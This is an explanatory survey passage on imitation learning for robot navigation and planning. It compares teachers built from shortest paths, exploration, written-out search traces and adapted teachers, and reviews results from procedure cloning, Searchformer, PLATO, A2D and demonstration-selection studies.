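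Researchers have not settled on one teacher for object search. The developers of a model described in the *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) decided against shortest paths, because a robot looking for an unseen object has to inspect rooms and back out of dead ends. They generated 2 million training examples from routes that do this:

- Software reduces the map of a building to a network of thin lines that run down the middle of its corridors and rooms.
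- It picks a random start and a random end point on this network.
- At each junction the route takes a random branch. At a dead end it goes back and tries another, until it reaches the branch with the end point.
- At the end, the robot turns in a random direction, and a vision-language model names an object it can see. That object becomes the goal of the demonstration.

The random choices suit a student that doesn't know where the goal is, and the demonstrations include wrong turns and the way back from them. But these routes don't reflect where objects usually are, because the software chooses the route before it has a target. The route may even pass another object of the same kind as the target without stopping.

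Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) returned to human demonstrations in *IntentNav*, replaying about 24,000 of those collected for *Habitat-Web*. Their student builds a map and chooses which frontier to explore next, rather than being trained to copy each move. A conventional controller then drives the robot there. If the robot detects a possible target, the student can choose that instead of a frontier.

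The recordings don't include the person's choices of frontier, so software has to infer them from the moves. At each moment, it lists the frontiers on the map so far. It then looks ahead in the recording, past at least six forward moves, to the first point where one of these frontiers has disappeared because the person explored it. It labels the frontier furthest from any that remain as the one the person was probably heading for. Training also gives partial credit for other frontiers in nearly the same direction.

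The researchers compared several ways of choosing where to go, using a later version of the HM3D test, called HM3D-v2:

| Student | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Copies individual moves from camera images | 35.4% | 14.2% |
| Chooses a frontier at random | 58.7% | 22.3% |
| Writes out the coordinates of its next destination | 68.4% | 26.9% |
| Chooses a frontier as people did | 82.2% | 38.5% |

Choosing frontiers at random beat cloning human moves by 23 points. Some of that gap comes from the clone's poor memory, since it saw only five past images. The clone also had to get every move right, whereas the frontier policies made a decision only once every few steps and left the movement to a controller. This shortens the horizon, because each episode contains fewer decisions that can go wrong. Learning from human demonstrations which frontier to choose added another 23 points. Cloning's poor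 record in object search may therefore come partly from copying the wrong kind of decision.

Other systems reach similar results with different teachers. Cai and colleagues list several that learned from shortest paths, including Uni-NaVid, which scored 73.7 per cent on HM3D-v2, and the supervised version of Hydra-Nav, which scored 72.9 per cent. The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* gives 75.6 per cent on the same test for the model trained on random exploration. OmniNav, which learned from both kinds of route, reached only 56.1 per cent.

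Students trained on shortest paths have almost caught up since 2023, when the figure was 6.4 per cent. But their results are weak evidence about shortest paths alone, because these systems differ in much more than the teacher. They start from large models that have already learned to recognise objects and relate them to rooms, and Uni-NaVid was also trained with DAgger. SysNav, which has no navigation training and uses a vision-language model to plan the search, reached 80.8 per cent, close to the best result from a trained student.

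Progress looks slower on the older HM3D test, where Cai and colleagues' student reached 70.5 per cent. Ramrakhya and colleagues' student had reached 70.4 per cent in 2023, on what appears to be the same set of episodes. But it had trained on homes from the same collection as the test, using human demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning, while Cai and colleagues' student had trained only on a different collection and without reinforcement learning.

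Cai and colleagues also ran their student on a wheeled robot, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, in real buildings with goals 10 to 30 metres away. The student found the object in 52.7 per cent of 55 trials. Most failures came from missed detections, errors in tracking the robot's position, and trouble in narrow passages, and few came from choosing the wrong place to search.

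## Does it help if the teacher shows how it found the path?

A planner's demonstration usually includes the moves but not the search that produced them. If the student sees the whole maze, including the walls and the goal, it has all the planner's information, so there is no imitation gap. But it still has to work out the route, and a list of correct moves doesn't show it how.

### A small maze

A robot in cell A of this maze has to reach cell I:

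| G | H | I |
|---|---|---|
| D | wall | wall |
| A | B | C |

The correct first move is up, because the corridor through B ends at C. Moving the wall above C to cell G would change only two cells of the picture, but the correct first move would then be right instead of up.

For this decision, ordinary cloning trains the student on the picture and the label "up". The planner found that move by breadth-first search, which spreads out from the robot one step at a time and records the move that first entered each cell. When the search reaches the goal, it traces the route back to the robot.

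| Step | New entries on the map |
|---|---|
| 1 | B: right; D: up |
| 2 | C: right; G: up |
| 3 | H: right |
| 4 | I: right (goal reached) |
| 5 to 8 | Tracing back from I: H leads right, G leads right, D leads up, A leads up |

A student that learns the computation has to predict all eight maps, each from the one before, and then the move "up". During the outward search, each map follows from the last by one rule, which is to mark every open cell next to a marked one. The rule is the same in every maze, and a single search contains many examples of it. Predicting "up" directly from the picture requires a more complicated rule.

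### Procedure cloning

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, turned this idea into a training method. With s for the picture of the maze, x₁ to x_L for the maps and a for the teacher's move, the loss for one decision is

$$-\log p(a \mid x_L) - \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \log p(x_\ell \mid x_{\ell-1}), \qquad x_0 = s$$

The loss in ordinary cloning has only one term, −log p(a|s). After training, the student no longer has the planner. It generates one map after another until the robot's own cell contains a traced-back move, and then makes that move. If this hasn't happened after 100 maps, it moves at random.

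The researchers trained students on between 5 and 40 mazes with long, winding corridors and tested them on 10 mazes with new layouts. Procedure cloning reached the goal in every test. Ordinary cloning never reached it in the larger test mazes, of 32 by 32 cells, although with enough demonstrations it succeeded almost every time in the mazes it had trained on. A bigger network didn't help it generalise.

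Another student received the same search maps but predicted them as a side task, separately from the move. This helped in mazes of 16 by 16 cells but not in the larger ones, so the extra data alone can't explain the result. For the maps to help in the larger mazes, the student had to compute its move from them.

Errors could compound along a chain of predicted maps, since each map is the input for the next. Yang and colleagues found that this compounding error became negligible once the student had trained on about ten mazes.

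### Other tasks, and what the teacher must provide

The same method helped a simulated four-legged robot in new mazes. The student copied the search for the next waypoint, and a second part of the policy turned the waypoint into joint movements.

In another task, two robot arms swept a pile of particles into two bowls. The scripted teacher used exact positions from the simulator to calculate a target point, either the centre of the pile or the position of a bowl. The student learned to predict this point from camera images before predicting the arms' movements. With 1,000 demonstrations, the student got 83.9 per cent of the particles into the bowls, compared with 78.2 per cent for the previous best method. Both figures are the best reached during training, so they are somewhat inflated.

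Yang and colleagues also used five simplified Atari games, in which the teacher simulated many possible futures before each move. Recording the whole search would have been unwieldy, so they kept only the best sequence of moves it found and a picture of the state that sequence led to. The student predicted the picture first and then the moves in reverse order, finishing with the one to make now. It scored higher than the other clones when the game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, a condition in which the teacher's search performed poorly.

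Procedure cloning needs a teacher whose intermediate steps someone can record. A planning program qualifies, and a person might if they can explain each decision. The designer may need trial and error to choose which steps to record. The student also needs much more computation per move.

Procedure cloning doesn't close the imitation gap, because the student must also be able to reproduce the steps from its own observations. The sweeping student could estimate from images what its teacher read from the simulator. In the T-shaped maze, the planner searches a map that the student can't see, so a student that copied the search would have to guess the goal's position before searching.

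### New walls, new starts and new goals

Ordinary cloning's score of 0 per cent came after training on very few mazes. Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025) tested imitation methods with more, much smaller mazes in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*. Their Labyrinth benchmark shows the student the whole maze and never uses the same layout for both training and testing. The main experiment used 100 training mazes of five by five cells, always with the start in the lower left corner and the goal in the upper right.

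Four of the six methods learn from the teacher's recorded actions. The other two, BCO and IUPE, learn only from the resulting states. The table gives success rates. Two sets of 100 mazes have new walls, while the mazes in the last two columns have the original walls but a different start or goal.

| Method | Training mazes | New walls, two sets | New start | New start and goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
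| Cloning | 37% | 6%, 2% | 40% | 0% |
| DAgger | 57% | 5%, 4% | 62% | 0% |
| GAIL | 61% | 9%, 3% | 68% | 0% |
| BCO | 70% | 2%, 3% | 73% | 0% |
| SQIL | 4% | 1%, 0% | 9% | 0% |
| IUPE | 75% | 21%, 5% | 80% | 0% |

DAgger's corrections helped in the training mazes but hardly at all in mazes with new walls. The corrections show the student how to recover in a maze it was trained on, which is little use if it can't interpret a new layout.

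The students did even worse when the goal was moved, probably because it never moved during training, so they could ignore it and learn one good move for each cell. Such a student can cope with a new start, but it heads for the old corner when the goal is elsewhere. A few students reached moved goals in smaller mazes, with success rates of 3 to 21 per cent on four-by-four grids.

Much of the failure with new walls came from weak training. When Gavenski and Rodrigues trained the clone ten times as long, its success on the second set rose from 2 to 34 per cent, and a stronger image network raised it to 53 per cent. Both versions solved every training maze. So ordinary cloning can learn something that carries over to new layouts, at least in a maze of 25 cells. The benchmark did not include procedure cloning.

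### How correct answers can hide the hard decision

Language models learn to write by a form of cloning called next-token prediction. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model learns to predict each token from the correct tokens before it. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a path-finding task that this training fails to teach, even though the model sees the entire map.

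The map is a star, with several arms extending from a central start. For example, one arm might run 7, 2, 9, 4 and another 7, 5, 1, 8. The model reads the links in random order, along with the start (7) and the goal (4). It has to write the path 7, 2, 9, 4.

During training, the model already has the correct 2 when it predicts 9, so it only has to find the link that begins with 2 and copy the number at the other end. It can get the 4 the same way. Only the first step out of the centre, where both 2 and 5 are possible, requires looking ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this copying trick the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues.

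A simple way to choose the first step is to start at the goal and follow the links back to the centre. The model could have learned to do this from the labels for the later nodes, but the cheat already fits them, so it learns nothing more from them. That leaves only the label for the first step, and a partly correct method does no better on it than a wrong one. If each of five steps back could use any of ten operations, the model would have to find one combination in 100,000. The researchers argue, without a formal proof, that the time needed to learn the first step can therefore grow exponentially with the length of the path, though a model that can already trace paths could avoid the problem.

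They trained several models on 200,000 examples each. These are the results on new graphs for the largest, GPT-2 Large:

| Arms | Nodes on the path | Ordinary training | Correct answer hidden | Path written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5% | 0% | 99.9% |

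Ordinary training did about as well as choosing an arm at random. On the 20-node path, a model that guesses the first step and copies the rest gets 97.5 per cent of the tokens right on average, much like the student that guesses only at junctions.

The mistake comes at the first step, so it isn't compounding error. Given the correct first node, a small model completed even 40-node paths almost perfectly. It isn't the imitation gap either, since the prompt contains the goal. A student's agreement with the teacher can therefore level off at a decision because the student never learned the computation behind it, even when it has all the information.

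Writing the path backwards removes the difficulty. Only one link leads into each node, so each step from the goal back to the centre is a lookup. The teacher shows the same nodes as before, but in an order that reveals how to find them.

### Changing the training instead

The column headed "Correct answer hidden" shows a different remedy, in which the model has to predict the whole path without seeing any of it, so it can't copy from the previous node. In these runs, accuracy rose first for the nodes nearest the goal, which suggests the model had learned to work backwards. But the method failed on the largest graphs, and smaller models mostly couldn't learn from it. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that it did not work consistently.

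Later attempts have made the model predict more of the future at each step. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that predicting several tokens at once solves simple star graphs and helps with arithmetic puzzles and logic problems. However, *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) found that multi-token prediction failed on stars with five arms and five-node paths. A model that also learned the order in which tokens would appear solved them perfectly. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that a model trained to predict its own next internal state succeeded on every star tested.

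Diffusion language models, which can fill in the tokens of an answer in any order, are another option. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), several reached nearly perfect accuracy, but some training runs stalled, depending on their random starting weights. A version that had to write from left to right in blocks went back to guessing the first step.

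These results support the view in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) that the failure comes from the training objective, since the same kind of network can represent the solution.

### Teaching a language model to search

The other approach is to keep next-token prediction and put the search into the text. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, did this for Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a short example with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and the target 10. The search goes like this:

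- Try 2 × 5 = 10. This leaves 3 and 10, which give 13 or 7, so go back.
- Try 2 × 3 = 6. This leaves 5 and 6, which give 11 or 1, so go back.
- Try 2 + 3 = 5. This leaves 5 and 5, which add up to 10.

An ordinary demonstration would contain only the steps that reach the answer, 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 + 5 = 10. Gandhi and colleagues trained one model on clean solutions like this to 500,000 four-number problems, and another on written-out searches for the same problems, produced by 12 simple search strategies. Although only 57 per cent of the searches found an answer, the model trained on them solved 51.3 per cent of new problems, while the model trained on clean solutions solved 25.7 per cent.

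The search model then trained on its own successful searches, and two versions of this training improved it by 5 to 6 percentage points. The improved models solved about 36 per cent of a sample of problems that the original searches had failed to solve, and about 4 per cent of a sample that none of the 12 strategies could solve.

*Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) used mazes and Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares. The teacher was A\*, a search that always explores next from the position with the lowest total of distance travelled and estimated distance left. The teacher's text records each position the search adds to its list to explore and each one it finishes with, followed by the best plan.

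In mazes, models trained on these records did much better than models trained on plans alone when there were 100,000 examples or fewer. With more data, the plan-only models began to catch up. Model size also narrowed the gap in Sokoban:

| Model size | Optimal solutions, plan only | Optimal solutions, search and plan |
|---|---|---|
| 45 million parameters | 86.8% | 90.8% |
| 175 million | 90.0% | 93.2% |
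| 757 million | 92.2% | not tested |

Lehnert and colleagues then had the smallest search model attempt each training puzzle 32 times, and retrained it on the shortest search that ended in an optimal plan. After three rounds, the resulting Searchformer solved 93.7 per cent of puzzles optimally and used 26.8 per cent fewer search steps than A\*. But writing out the searches made the model's output 10 to 100 times longer.

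### When the search doesn't help

A model that writes out a search can try many answers, while a model trained on clean solutions normally gives one. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared the two more fairly by giving them the same amount of computation. The clean-solution model used its computation for several independent attempts, and counted as successful if any of them was right. It beat the search model at Countdown but lost to it at Sudoku.

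In Countdown, the search model had copied its teacher's mistakes, making more of them on problems where the teacher had made more. The clean-solution model usually found an answer within ten attempts. The teacher's quality may also explain why the search model did better in Sudoku, since the teacher's search solved 98 per cent of the Sudoku puzzles but only 57 per cent of the Countdown problems.

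Writing out every step was also wasteful. When Qin and colleagues left out the last step of each search, so that the model had to do it internally, the search model roughly matched the clean-solution model at Countdown. Reinforcement learning afterwards helped the search model a lot, because it could now find better strategies than its teacher's. The clean-solution model became more accurate on a single attempt but gained less from making several attempts.

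Independent attempts are useful only if something can pick out the right one. That is easy in both games. A robot could check proposed routes in the same way if it had a map, but otherwise it would have to drive each one.

The benefit may not even depend on the search matching the maze. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained some models on A\* search records for 30 by 30 mazes, and others on swapped records, in which the correct path followed a search from a different maze. The models trained on swapped records did about as well as those trained on the right searches, and better on unfamiliar types of maze. Both groups did better than models trained on paths alone. Even the models trained on the right searches often wrote an invalid search and then a correct path. *Position* (2025) adds that accuracy fell only when the training data mixed correct and swapped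 searches.

One possible explanation is that the extra text gives the model more computation before it answers, whatever the text describes. The model can still read the original maze when it writes the path, so it can do so without using the search. Yang and colleagues' maze student could not do this, because it chose its move from the last map alone. If its training maps had come from other mazes, it could not have learned which way to go.

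## Can a teacher be made easier to copy?

Writing out the search leaves the teacher's route unchanged. Other methods replace it with one the student can follow, even if that route is slightly worse.

A teacher that performs well can be hard to copy. Its moves may depend on details the student can't see, which creates the imitation gap. It may drive through an opening with 2 centimetres to spare on each side, where a student whose steering is off by 5 centimetres would hit the side. And if two routes are equally good, it may sometimes take one and sometimes the other, so the same view comes with different labels.

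### Two routes round a pillar

A robot stands in the middle of the bottom row of a three-by-three grid. A pillar fills the centre cell, and the goal is in the middle of the top row. The robot can go left, up, up, right, or it can go right, up, up, left. The teacher takes each route half the time.

A student that copies these moves first goes left or right with probability 0.5 each. Either route works, and from then on the robot's position shows which one it is on. The student always reaches the goal, even though it agrees with the teacher on only 3.5 of 4 moves on average.

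Now suppose the robot steers by angle, and the teacher sets off 60 degrees to the left or right of straight ahead. A student trained on squared error has to predict a single angle, a. Its average error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a+60)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-60)^2 = a^2 + 3600$$

The mean squared error is lowest at a = 0, which sends the robot straight into the pillar. Steering 60 degrees to either side would avoid the pillar but has twice the error. If we treat the robot as a point, it must steer more than 45 degrees to clear the pillar's corner. The average of the teacher's steering angles is that large only if the teacher picks the same side more than 87.5 per cent of the time.

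A teacher that always goes left removes the problem without lengthening the trip, because both routes are equally short. Changing the student can also work. A student can keep left and right as separate options if it assigns a probability to each of many angles, or if it uses a diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing random noise.

### Coaching

He, Daumé and Eisner (2012), in *Imitation Learning by Coaching*, proposed replacing the ideal teacher with a coach that shows good actions within the student's reach. Training proceeds as in DAgger, but in round i, the label for state s is

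$$\tilde{a} = \arg\max_a \left[\lambda_i \cdot \text{score}_i(s,a) - L(s,a)\right]$$

L is the loss the action causes in the task, and the score measures how likely the current student is to choose that action. With λ at 0, the coach always shows the action with the lowest loss.

Suppose the best action has a loss of 0 and a score of 0.1, while a slightly worse one has a loss of 0.2 and a score of 0.7. With λ = 1, λ times the score minus the loss is 0.1 for the best action and 0.5 for the other, so the coach shows the worse action. It switches to the best one when λ falls below a third. In the experiments, λ was 0 in the first round, because there was no student yet. It was 1 in the second round and then shrank by a factor of about 2.7 each round. If the scores stayed the same, the coach would switch in round four. When two actions have the same loss, any positive λ makes the coach recommend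 the one the student already prefers.

The guarantee has the same form as DAgger's uHε, but ε now measures errors against the coach's actions, which can be easier to match. This advantage comes from the early rounds, because as λ shrinks, the coach eventually recommends the same actions as the ideal teacher. The advantage therefore gets smaller as more rounds are added to the average.

In the tests, which did not involve navigation, the student had to classify examples, such as handwritten digits, and was penalised for each measurement it used. The teacher knew the right answer, so it could pick the measurements that pointed to it. On the digits, DAgger improved sharply in its second round, while coaching improved in smaller steps and ended with a higher reward. Coaching also did better than DAgger in almost all settings on the three datasets, but its students remained far behind the teacher.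 The researchers attribute this gap to the limited range of policies the student could learn. The teacher's knowledge of the answer must also explain part of it, and a more flexible student could not make up for that.

### A planner that leans towards the student

In coaching, a half-trained student still has to act, which can destroy a drone. Kahn, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *PLATO*, kept the student away from the controls. Their teacher is a planner that knows the drone's true state and replans at every step. It chooses its policy π by minimising

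$$J_t(\pi) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid o)\big)$$

The first term is the expected cost of the rest of the flight. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the planner's action probabilities and the student's at the current step. Each step of training then goes like this:

- The planner picks an action using this objective, and the drone carries it out.
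- The planner works out what it would have done with λ = 0.
- The software records that second action as the label for the student's observation.

The student retrains on all the labels after each round. Its preferences affect where the drone goes but not what the planner recommends there. With λ at 0 this is ordinary cloning, and as λ grows it approaches DAgger with the student in full control. The method serves a similar purpose to noise matched to the student's errors, but here the planner flies the drone more as this student would in that particular state. It does not close the imitation gap, because the labels still come from a planner that does not account for what the student can see.

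Kahn and colleagues proved a bound that grows in proportion to the horizon, like DAgger's, if the planner can quickly recover from the student's mistakes. The proof requires λ to be large enough to keep the divergence at about 1/H² in every state. For a horizon of 100 steps, that is roughly one ten-thousandth, which leaves the planner little freedom to avoid a crash the student is heading for. In practice, they raised λ from 0 until the planner's own flying began to worsen, and a fairly wide range of values worked.

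The PLATO experiments used a simulated drone flying through a winding canyon at 6 metres per second and a forest at 2. The student received either laser distance measurements or a camera image of 5 by 20 pixels. Students trained with PLATO learned faster than those trained with DAgger or coaching, and eventually flew for as long or longer before crashing. Some versions of DAgger reached similar flight times, but with many more crashes during training. PLATO averaged less than one crash per two-minute round, about the same as the planner alone. The rate stayed this low even when training moved from the canyon to the forest, where students trained only in the canyon crashed often.

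More information did not always make the planner easier to copy. Students that used the sensors did much better than a student with exact position data and a map of nearby obstacles. The position data and map were enough to choose good actions, but the rule for choosing actions from them was harder to learn.

### Scoring the teacher by its student's results

When the teacher is a trained network, further training can change what it recommends. *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (Warrington, Lavington and colleagues, 2020) optimises the teacher for the reward its student will get. A perfect copy averages the teacher's behaviour over all states that look the same to the student, so the paper's algorithm, A2D (adaptive asymmetric DAgger), searches for the teacher whose average earns the most reward. It repeats three steps. The student acts, perhaps with some help from the teacher in early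 rounds. Reinforcement learning then trains the teacher to favour actions that turned out well when the student carried on afterwards. Finally, the student trains to imitate the changed teacher.

One test of A2D uses a frozen lake with a patch of weak ice that only the teacher can see. (This is not Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake*.) Each move gives a reward of −2, reaching the goal gives 20, and falling through the ice gives −100. An informed teacher crosses the ice and averages 10.66. Its clone also crosses but cannot see the weak patch, and averages −26.6. Walking round the lake scores 4. A2D gives crossing a low value because the student often falls through, so the teacher learns to walk round.

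Tiger Door is a similar world in which pressing a button reveals the hazard. The informed teacher skips the button and earns a reward of 6, but its clone averages −54. A student that presses the button can earn 2. In both worlds, A2D reliably found the best policy available to the student, in about as many steps as reinforcement learning needed with full information.

The researchers also simulated a car passing a parked truck, with a child running out from behind it in half the trials. The teacher knew whether the child was there and drove at the speed limit if there was no child. Its clone sped up every time and braked too late when the child ran out. The A2D student learned more slowly but avoided collisions.

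*Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) points out that A2D needs a teacher it can modify and train from scratch alongside the student. That rules out people and most existing planners. The method also needs a reward, which cloning does not.

### Penalising what the student can't predict

Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, use a simpler objective. The teacher trains by reinforcement learning to maximise

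$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a) - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid o)\big)\right]$$

The penalty steers the teacher away from places where the student can't predict the teacher's actions. A second part of the update directly makes the teacher's actions more like the student's. Producing a camera image for every step would be slow, so another network learns to predict the student's actions from the teacher's own inputs. Teacher and student also share the final layer that turns internal features into actions.

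In the first test, a maze of safe cells and lava fills the middle of a grid. The teacher can tell the two apart, but the student can't. An ordinary teacher walks through the maze, and neither cloning nor DAgger produces a student that can follow. The penalty on divergence between teacher and student has a weight of 1.9 here. If the teacher is certain of its move and the student gives two moves equal probability, the divergence is 0.69, so the penalty for that step is 1.3. This exceeds the reward of 0.5 for reaching a new cell on the safe path. The adapted teacher walks round the outside, and its student reached the goal in every test.

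The penalty measures how much the student and teacher disagree, regardless of how much harm the disagreement does. Suppose each step in the T-shaped maze reduces the reward by 1. The shortest-path teacher disagrees with its clone only at the junction, where the divergence is again 0.69. The searching teacher takes 10 more steps on average, but the student can copy it exactly. Searching scores higher only if the penalty's weight exceeds 10/0.69, or about 14. With a lower weight, the direct route still scores higher, even though its clone fails half the time. Warrington and colleagues' objective avoids this problem by using the student's own reward.

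### When does a worse teacher pay off?

The student's reward equals the teacher's reward minus the gap between them. Adapting the teacher therefore helps only if it shrinks the gap by more than it lowers the teacher's reward. On the frozen lake, adapting the teacher lowers its reward by 6.66 but eliminates a gap of 37.26, so the student's reward rises by 30.6.

| Task | Original teacher | Its student | Student of the adapted teacher |
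|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, reward | 10.66 | −26.6 | 4 |
| Tiger Door, reward | 6 | −54 | 2 |
| Drone avoiding pillars, success | over 98% | 38% | 46% |
| Robot arm opening a drawer, success | 100% | 61% | 88% |

The last two rows come from Messikommer and colleagues. Their adapted teachers matched the success rates of the original ones, at over 98 per cent for the drone and 100 per cent for the arm. The drone's teacher learned to point the camera roughly in the direction of flight, so its student saw more of the obstacles. The arm's teacher learned not to block the camera's view of the drawer handle.

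These two rows compare students with the same network design. Ordinary cloning did much worse, succeeding 5 per cent of the time with the drone and 16 per cent with the drawer. DAgger reached 8 and 34 per cent. Most of the drone's improvement over DAgger therefore came from parts of the method other than adapting the teacher, such as the shared layer. The 8 points from adapting the teacher could be chance, because there were only three training runs and the results without adaptation varied by about 11 points. The evidence is stronger for the drawer, where the gain was 27 points over five runs.

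### A program and a trained agent as demonstrators

A teacher can also be easier to copy because it works the same way as the student. In *BabyAI*, Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) compared two demonstrators in a grid world where the student follows written instructions and sees only the seven-by-seven block of cells in front of it. One was a hand-written program that kept track of which cells it had seen and used only information it could have gained by exploring. The other was an agent trained by reinforcement learning, with the same network design as the student.

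The table shows how many thousands of demonstrations a student needed to reach 99 per cent success. The ranges are 99 per cent credible intervals.

| Task | Program | Trained agent | Program, adding tasks the student failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball, among grey boxes | 8.4–12.4 | 1.5–2.1 | 1.7–1.9 |
| Go to the red ball, among varied objects | 49.7–62.0 | 36.6–44.5 | 31.8–36.0 |
| Go to a named object | 148–193 | 74–82 | 93–107 |

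In the easiest task, students that learned from the program needed four to eight times as many demonstrations as students that learned from the trained agent. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues suggest this is because the trained agent and its students share a network design, though they did not test other designs. Their explanation fits Foster and colleagues' theory, which requires the student's policy class to contain the teacher's policy. A trained agent with the same network as the student meets that condition automatically, but a program with its own list of subgoals may not.

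However, training the agent took about 16,000 to 17,000 episodes in the easiest of the three tasks and around a million in the hardest. That much practice makes sense if episodes are easy to run or many students will use the demonstrations, but not if the aim is to avoid practice altogether.

The last column shows an option that takes less work. The program stayed the same, but after a small starting set it demonstrated only tasks the current student had failed. This saved about as many demonstrations as changing the demonstrator. In *Know Thy Student*, Wang, Wu and Goodman (2022) went further and had the teacher test the student before demonstrating anything. In their grid worlds, the teacher asked what the student would do in five chosen cells, estimated where the student didn't know the way, and demonstrated routes from there. They report that the student needed between 2 and 16,000 times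 fewer training steps than one learning alone, although it learned from rewards in the recordings rather than by cloning.

### Simplifying human demonstrations

Software can adjust the recordings of human demonstrators, who can't be retrained to suit a particular network. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) assume that people intend something simpler than what they do. Their method, Counter-BC, treats every action within a distance Δ of the recorded one as something the person might have meant. It then trains a policy to be as certain as possible about its action in each state while staying within these limits. A larger Δ gives a simpler policy that may be further from the demonstrations, so they recommend a small Δ for experts and a larger one for beginners. They tested the method with 20 human demonstrators, including on a robot arm playing air hockey, and report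 that it produced better policies than other methods that use only recordings.

Counter-BC is meant for demonstrators who share the same intention, and the pillar example illustrates why. The recorded angles are 60 degrees left and 60 degrees right. When Δ is below 60 degrees, no single angle is close enough to both. When Δ is between 60 and 105 degrees, some angles are close enough, but they all lead into the pillar. The method can smooth out unsteady demonstrations, but a disagreement about the route needs another solution, such as asking everyone to pass on the left.

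### Selecting demonstrations

Another option is to drop the demonstrations that are hard to learn from. *CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on recordings of six people of differing skill performing robot-arm tasks, all successfully. The table gives success rates for diffusion policies on a task called *square*. Policies trained on all 300 demonstrations succeeded 79.7 per cent of the time.

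| Demonstrations kept | Random | Shortest | CUPID | Most varied paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.8% | 41.7% |
| 150 | 70.7% | 76.5% | 77.2% | 68.5% |
| 225 | 76.3% | 80.4% | 82.0% | 77.0% |

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes CUPID, a method that runs a trained student and estimates which demonstrations contributed to its successes. Keeping the shortest half of the demonstrations was significantly better than keeping a random half, but no selection was significantly better than using them all. In a second evaluation of the same training runs, with more test episodes and other changes, an apparent 10-point gain from selection became a 1-point loss.

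Skill alone did not make a good training set. Although 60 of the 75 shortest demonstrations came from the most skilled people, training on them worked no better than training on 75 random ones. Training on 75 demonstrations chosen for variety worked much worse. Of those, 51 came from the least skilled people and only two from the most skilled.

*Quality over Quantity* (2026) reports a much larger benefit. On a real robot, its selection method achieved 86.7 per cent success, compared with 56.7 per cent for the best alternative. But its recordings included failed attempts, so part of the benefit came from removing bad examples. *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (2026) selects demonstrations to suit the student. It estimates how each one would change the student's policy, using only that policy's predictions. It reports success rates as high as those of more demanding methods that measure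 each demonstration's effect on performance.

These tests used robot arms, and the same rules could make the student worse at searching for a hidden goal. In the T-shaped maze, the searching teacher looks left first, so keeping the shortest half of its demonstrations would keep only the episodes with the goal on the left. The student would never see the teacher turn back from an empty end, and its success rate would fall from 100 to 50 per cent.
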